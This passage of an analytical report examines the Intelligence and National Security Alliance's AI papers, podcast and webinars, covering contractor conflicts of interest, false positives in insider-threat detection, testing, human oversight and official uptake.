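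Contractors know these systems because they build them, and few other people know how a model behaves on an agency's network. This is a good reason to ask for their advice, but they can also have a commercial interest in the systems. GDIT, which sponsored INSF's 2024 webinars, has both the knowledge and the interest. Its web page *Transforming Insider Threat Detection with Generative AI* promotes AI as a way to catch disloyal or careless employees.

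The reply does not justify letting contractors oversee tests of their own products. INSA wanted the consortia to publish "independent testing" and manage the experts, but it proposed no rules on conflicts of interest. The government could keep most of the expertise by choosing the testers itself and excluding anyone who works for the supplier or a close competitor.

The response also cites little evidence. Five of its seven footnotes link to existing programs or tools that INSA wanted to copy or build on, and none of these cites research on whether registries, training centers or red teams work. The other two refer to INSA's own publications. Tran and colleagues found that more than half of the commenters they checked had also cited their own work at least once.

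One of those two links is wrong. INSA wrote that it was building on its "2023 cyber partnership white papers", but the footnote links to *NEW Video Highlighting the Importance of OSINT* (2023), a press release for the video that Janes sponsored. INSA did publish a white paper on offensive cyber operations that year, so this may be a simple mistake.

### AI in insider risk management, August 2025

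INSA released its next paper on AI, *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025), on August 6. INSA's Insider Threat Subcommittee wrote it for companies in the defense industry. The paper is about personnel security, which means protecting an organization from its own staff, whether they steal secrets or click on a bad link, and does not cover foreign intelligence.

The software collects information on each person's logins, file use and communications to build a baseline of normal behavior, and raises an alert when the person departs from it. An engineer who normally opens 40 files a day from one project might set off an alert by copying 3,000 files from another project on a Sunday night. She may be stealing them, or she may have a new assignment and a Monday deadline. The alert doesn't show which, so a person has to investigate.

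INSA also described software that reads staff messages for signs of anger or disengagement. It gave five cautions about such tools:

- **False positives:** the software may misread innocent behavior, and acting on the alert without a proper check can damage a person's reputation or lead to a lawsuit.
- **Bias:** a model may repeat the prejudices in its data.
- **Privacy:** constant monitoring can destroy trust and morale.
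- **Evasion:** a clever insider may disguise what he is doing.
- **Readiness:** the tools need clean data and staff who understand the results.

It made five recommendations. People should review the results before anyone acts on them, and departments such as IT, human resources and compliance should run the program together. Organizations should consider how to watch for disengaged staff without assuming they mean harm. Organizations should also keep testing and adjusting their models, and set clear policies and explain them to employees.

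Some of this advice conflicts. INSA listed automatic limits on a person's access as a benefit of AI, but the software could then lock the engineer out on Sunday night before anyone had reviewed the alert. Watching for disengagement also makes the privacy problem worse. INSA admitted the concerns about privacy and unfair assumptions, but left employers to work out how to monitor people responsibly.

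### Why most alerts are false

INSA gave no figures for false positives, and the problem is easy to underestimate without them. Take an invented company with 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are real insider threats. Its software catches 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other employees | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |

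Only about one alert in 12 is correct, even though the software seems very accurate, because there are 999 innocent employees for every real threat. Wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alerts. If the company cut the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent, it would have about 10 false alerts and 9 true ones. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) describes the same problem in a standard set of test data, where harmless activity vastly outnumbers harmful activity.

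Models with the same overall score can have very different false-positive rates. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test on synthetic data, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both scored 0.80 for their final verdicts. But DeepSeek had a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent and referred 3 people for further review, while Llama had a rate of 81.3 percent and referred 41. Although both models are older, buyers of newer ones should still ask for the false-positive rate.

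Measuring how many real threats a tool catches is also hard. PNNL's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a national laboratory's report on nuclear sites, lists scarce data among the main difficulties. If a company's software catches 9 of 10 past cases in a test, its true detection rate could still be as low as 60 percent.

Human review helps, but at two hours an alert, the invented company would spend about 200 hours clearing innocent people. At an INSA webinar on August 26, James Shappell, who runs the insider threat center at the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), also stressed keeping a person involved, MeriTalk reported. The same arithmetic applies to foreign intelligence when a tool looks for something rare, such as preparations for a coup, where an agency usually knows much less about the people it is watching than an employer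 does.

The paper's sources are uneven. Its 15 references include government guidance, but also pages from CrowdStrike, IBM, Syteca and Avatier, which all sell security products. INSA's advice on human oversight is sensible, but its source is Avatier. A more serious problem is the support for INSA's claim that government uses AI to catch spies by combining behavior patterns with "psychological profiling". The note for this claim describes automated monitoring that DCSA uses to look for unusual behavior. It mentions AI only in its heading and doesn't mention profiling.

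Two of the links, including the one to DCSA, end in a tag that names ChatGPT as the referring site, so somebody probably copied them from a ChatGPT answer. The tags do not show who wrote the text, or whether whoever cited the pages read them first.

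## The 2026 podcast and webinars, and how INSA's AI work was received

INSA's AI Subcommittee next took up the subject in a podcast. Chitra Sivanandam, the subcommittee's chair, hosted it with the vice chair, Yevgeniy Sirotin, a neuroscientist at the contractor SAIC who has tested AI systems for about a decade. INSA released seven episodes between April 20 and June 18, 2026, on how to put the government's AI Action Plan into practice:

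- April 20, *From Action Plan to Mission Impact*: the hosts introduce the series.
- April 23, *Data or Bust*: Sean Batir of the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS).
- May 7, *The Human Side of Mission Data*: Ian McCulloh of Johns Hopkins University.
- May 21, *Testing for Trust*: Mark Munsell, former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA).
- June 4, *Humans Still Required*: Missy Cummings of George Mason University.
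- June 18, *Allies, Adversaries, and AI*: Chip Usher of SCSP, on working with allies and competing with China.
- June 18, *Conclusion*: the hosts return to data quality, trust and the skills of the workforce.

INSA developed the podcast with insights from its councils and subcommittees, according to its *2027 All Source Podcast* (2026). The guests still spoke for themselves and differed on security, human oversight and how far to trust current models.

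### Data, labels and a human baseline

McCulloh, a retired Army officer who once led Accenture's federal AI practice, said in INSA's *The Human Side of Mission Data* that he had never really gotten a large improvement from a more sophisticated algorithm, and that his gains had almost always come from consistent labels, the answers people attach to examples to train a model.

McCulloh's main example came from US Central Command in about 2011. Staff there read websites and forums to judge whether each was pro-al-Qaeda or pro-American, which cost about $4 million a year in labor. McCulloh built a program to do this, but colleagues dismissed it because it was only 64 percent accurate. The command then had people judge the same sites, and they agreed with each other only 68 percent of the time. McCulloh concluded that the command was spending $4 million a year for a four-point improvement.

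That depends on what the command compared the program's answers with, which he did not say. If it used one person's labels, both figures measure agreement, and the program was nearly as good as a second person. If it used the correct answers, the program's figure measures accuracy, while the staff's measures agreement. Two people who are each right 80 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on a two-way choice 68 percent of the time, because both are right in 64 percent of cases and both wrong in 4 percent. In that case the staff were much more accurate than the program, at 80 percent to 64 percent.

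Either way, the command had spent the money without knowing how well its own staff did the job. McCulloh said that people very rarely measure this. An agency needs the figure to judge an AI tool, because a program that misses one important report in 20 is still an improvement if analysts miss two. The foundation had praised AI in its 2023 paper without making this comparison.

McCulloh also described a typical analyst at a large agency, who has a couple of hundred software tools and copies the results of one after another into a spreadsheet. The analyst spends hours lining up the columns and then throws the spreadsheet away. Katz had described much the same copying in 2020. McCulloh proposed dividing the work among several programs:

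1. A language model turns the analyst's question into database queries.
2. A second program merges the results and proves mathematically that they obey stated rules, such as one Social Security number per person.
3. The second program shows the analyst any gaps and contradictions.
4. A machine-learning model looks for patterns in the merged data.

He knew of only one intelligence agency testing this. The proof would be a real improvement on letting a language model merge the data, but it covers only the rules, so the record of a meeting that a source invented may still merge without error.

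Batir had been chief technology officer of Project Maven, a government program that uses AI to find objects in imagery. In INSA's *Data or Bust*, he said that Maven had relied on private companies to organize and label its data. The government gave all the contractors the same set of expected outputs and had a separate company run the tests, so that no contractor could make its own product look best. INSA's plan for consortia had no such safeguard. Sivanandam doubted the safeguard was enough, because testers have to know in advance roughly what to expect, and a model may fail in a way nobody thought to test.

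The guests also differed on security. Batir was fairly relaxed about data poisoning, in which an adversary plants false or doctored material in a model's data. In his experience, quality checks usually filter it out. He said AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can catch some of what a first check missed, though he admitted that this was not perfect. Munsell called AI security "a huge gap". He guessed that security takes 20 to 30 percent of the computing economy but only about 1 percent in AI. His worry applies well to open-source intelligence, because an adversary can publish whatever it likes for a model to find.

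### Testing for trust

Ordinary software should give a known result, so testers can write down the right answer beforehand. Munsell pointed out in INSA's *Testing for Trust* that this doesn't work for a model that offers three recommendations or writes a book chapter. He wanted agencies to settle three questions before they use a model:

- How good is it, by whatever statistical measure suits it?
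- Which jobs is it good enough for?
- How serious would a failure be in that job, and does the agency accept the risk?

Suppose a model leaves the main point out of 5 percent of the reports it summarizes. An agency might accept that in a tool that helps analysts decide what to read first, because they can still open the originals. It might reject the same model for overnight warnings of an attack, because it could be morning before anyone reads the originals.

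This scheme is clearer than the transition memo's call for testing, although Munsell left each organization to set its own thresholds. He thought agencies would need more staff to write rules on what a model may do, just when they were tempted to cut staff because of automation.

He had no complete answer for checking long outputs. Either a person reads the whole text, or another model does and someone has to check that model. A second model helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If the same false news story misled both, the second will probably miss the first one's error.

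Munsell also asked who is responsible when AI gets something wrong. Today, a doctor or accountant who uses AI still signs the work and answers for it in court. He expected that to change when models become better than the professionals, who would then refuse to take the blame for a model's failure.

### What a model can explain

Sirotin said during Batir's episode that language models can "more or less explain some of their reasoning", unlike older image-recognition systems. But an explanation is more text from the same model, and it may not describe how the model reached its answer. An analyst who passed it on to a policymaker could be giving the wrong reasons for the model's answer.

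Batir's own standard for explanation is easier for a model to meet. He wanted to know where the data came from and how the system turned them into an output. A search tool can record which documents it opened and which passages it used, and an analyst can check that record without understanding the model. The record would not show why the model gave one report more weight than another, so the analyst would still have to weigh the reports.

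### Why humans are still required

Cummings thought that people at every level trust AI too much. In INSA's *Humans Still Required*, she said that her students' grades had worsened over the past year. Some handed in assignments that still contained a chatbot's apology for being unable to do the task. She told one class not to put its drone data into a language model, but that was the first thing the students did. She has gone back to written exams without any technology.

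Batir saw the opposite problem. He was still hearing in 2026 that the models weren't good enough, and he blamed users who had never learned to write a good prompt. He said he had seen a carefully prompted model answer about as well as an entry-level analyst. He gave no test results, and his employer sells AI services to the government.

Cummings's doubts about language models' mathematics are out of date for the leading systems. Her point about checking still holds, because a better model gives people less reason to check. Sirotin had already said in the first episode, INSA's *From Action Plan to Mission Impact*, that overseeing AI may become harder as it improves. An analyst who checks 20 summaries a day will find a mistake every other day if one in 40 is wrong, but only about every ten working weeks if one in 1,000 is wrong, and she may well have stopped looking by then.

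Cummings wanted organizations to set up permanent AI training units, since the tools keep changing. She also wanted larger ones to place trainers inside working teams to see how people really use the software, because colleagues otherwise teach each other bad habits. When she was a Navy pilot, she and others learned from one another to use a bombing system to help them land, against instructions. This usually worked on a runway but could have killed them on a moving carrier.

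This goes well beyond the training modules in INSA's transition memo, and it might help with the "tool fatigue" that SCSP and ASPI found. It would also cost more, and small companies could not afford a trainer for every team. Cummings suggested they have at least one person follow the field. She disliked the title "AI champion" for this role and preferred "AI realist", because part of the job is to tell colleagues when a simpler tool would do.

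She also wanted agencies to sort tasks by the harm a mistake could do, and to require more skill for the riskier ones. People would have to prove more skill to help choose targets than to prepare documents. An agency could sort analysts' work the same way, from translating a routine news article at the low-risk end to warning of war at the high-risk end.

Cummings had heard companies refuse to run certain tests because they did not want to know the results in case somebody sued them. If this is common, it is a serious problem for INSA's proposed model registry, in which companies would report on their own models.

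McCulloh put less weight on human oversight than the transition memo, which called for it throughout. He asked when it becomes "ethical to take a human out of the loop", and argued that AI needs only to do better than people, whose mistakes can also cost lives. That is a reasonable rule for translation or sorting, where an agency can test AI and people on thousands of examples. It is hard to apply to a forecast of what a foreign leader will do, because there are few comparable cases on which to test either.

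### The foundation's 2026 webinars

The foundation devoted its 2026 workforce series to AI and the data AI needs. The contractor Booz Allen sponsored the series and supplied the recap and recording of the first webinar, according to INSA's *The Future of Data* (2026).

That webinar, on April 6, was about preparing data for agentic AI. The speakers were Linda Weissgold, who used to run analysis at the CIA, and Jim Hoskins of Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Weissgold put the responsibility on the analyst: "You are that last line of defense." She thought it would be unfair to tell policymakers that an answer came from a black box and nobody knew why.

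This is close to what Directive 203 requires, but agents make it harder. An agent might open 400 documents in several databases to answer one question. At two minutes each, an analyst would need more than 13 hours to check them all. Agencies would have to decide which steps the agent must record and which of those steps a person must check. INSA's recap does not cover this.

Hoskins thought the hardest part would be the policies on who may see what. Under the "need to know" rule, people with clearances may see only the classified material their work requires. An agent with the same access as the analyst using it may miss an important report in another office, but one with wider access could reveal material the analyst isn't allowed to see. Even saying "one report contradicts this" would reveal that the report exists. Hoskins suggested that the IC might eventually need AI to control the agents'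 access.

The second webinar, on June 8, covered AI "at the edge", close to military operations in the field. Katherine Bukolt, who heads DIA's MARS program for intelligence on foreign forces and infrastructure, wanted to preserve analytic tradecraft. She said the IC must "maintain oversight of how our analysts are using" AI, so that commanders can rely on what they receive. INSA's *The Future of the IC Workforce Series* (2026) summarizes her remarks but gives no details of how DIA maintains this oversight. Those details would be especially useful because there is little time for checking when a commander needs an answer in ten minutes.

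The other speaker, Justin Karneeb of the AI company Knexus, compared AI to the calculator, which changed people's work without removing the need to understand it. The comparison slightly overstates AI's reliability, because a working calculator gives the correct sum every time and its users seldom need to check the arithmetic.

INSA's pages have listed two dates for the third webinar, July 13 and December 7, 2026. The December date is the current one, since INSA was still taking registrations for it in late November. The webinar will cover how AI tools combine data and speed up analysis, and one of the four listed speakers is a director at Booz Allen. INSA's page for the series lists no paper yet, and the last webinar has not yet taken place.

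### Official action and the 2026 summit

Many officials agree with INSA about AI, but it is much harder to find any who cite its papers, or to show that an agency acted differently because of them.

In March 2026 ODNI announced that it was developing a policy framework, governance and standards to speed up the use of AI. The announcement, *DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort* (2026), applies these to "cybersecurity and other critical technology" and does not mention analysis or INSA. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) does not mention INSA either, although Defense One has held panels with INSA. ODNI was still working on the framework in August, according to Host's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology* (2026).

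INSA had asked for AI rules for intelligence work in December 2024, but ODNI had other reasons to write them. The White House had told ODNI to produce an AI assurance standard. The law also requires ODNI's director to maintain up-to-date rules on how the agencies buy, build and use AI, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026). ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, a directive that carries out President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, had already created a chief AI officer for the whole IC.

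Congress came closer to one of INSA's specific ideas in a December 2025 law. It requires the IC's chief information officer to identify AI systems that other agencies could reuse and to promote sharing them, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025). It also requires agencies to track how their AI systems perform. These requirements would serve some of the purposes of INSA's model registry inside the IC, but without the model cards, the blockchain or the rewards for companies. Sharing software to avoid paying for it twice is an obvious idea, so the resemblance is weak evidence of INSA's influence.

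The same is true of partnerships with companies, which INSA has recommended since at least 2013. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that a June 2026 presidential memo directed ODNI and the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the companies that make the most advanced AI. Those companies had their own reasons to want such relationships, whether or not INSA recommended them.

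INSA and AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, co-host the yearly Intelligence and National Security Summit. At the 2026 summit, Major General Robert Kinney of DIA said his agency has beginner, middle and top tiers of AI training. He expected analysts to build their own AI agents one day. The tiers are similar to the "foundational and intermediate" training in INSA's transition memo, but most training has levels. AFCEA's account of the panel, *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026), does not mention INSA's papers.

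Ideas may also pass from the agencies to INSA. Munsell and Batir had worked on AI in government before they joined the podcast, and Bukolt was running a DIA program when she spoke at the webinar. Their support for testing, good data and human judgment may simply mean that INSA invited people who already held these views.

### Press and scholars

Little independent discussion of the podcast or the 2026 webinars has come to light. Trade press reports on some of INSA's earlier work, such as MeriTalk's articles on the foundation's 2022 paper and the August 2025 webinar on insider risk, mostly repeated what INSA or its speakers had said. ClearanceJobs, which also publishes news for people with security clearances, supports the 2026 series, and its vice president for content is the moderator.

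It is less clear how scholars have received the AI papers. The best-documented outside use of INSA's technical work is still the IBM Center's 2017 report, but that report was about insider threats and came seven years before INSA had an AI subcommittee.
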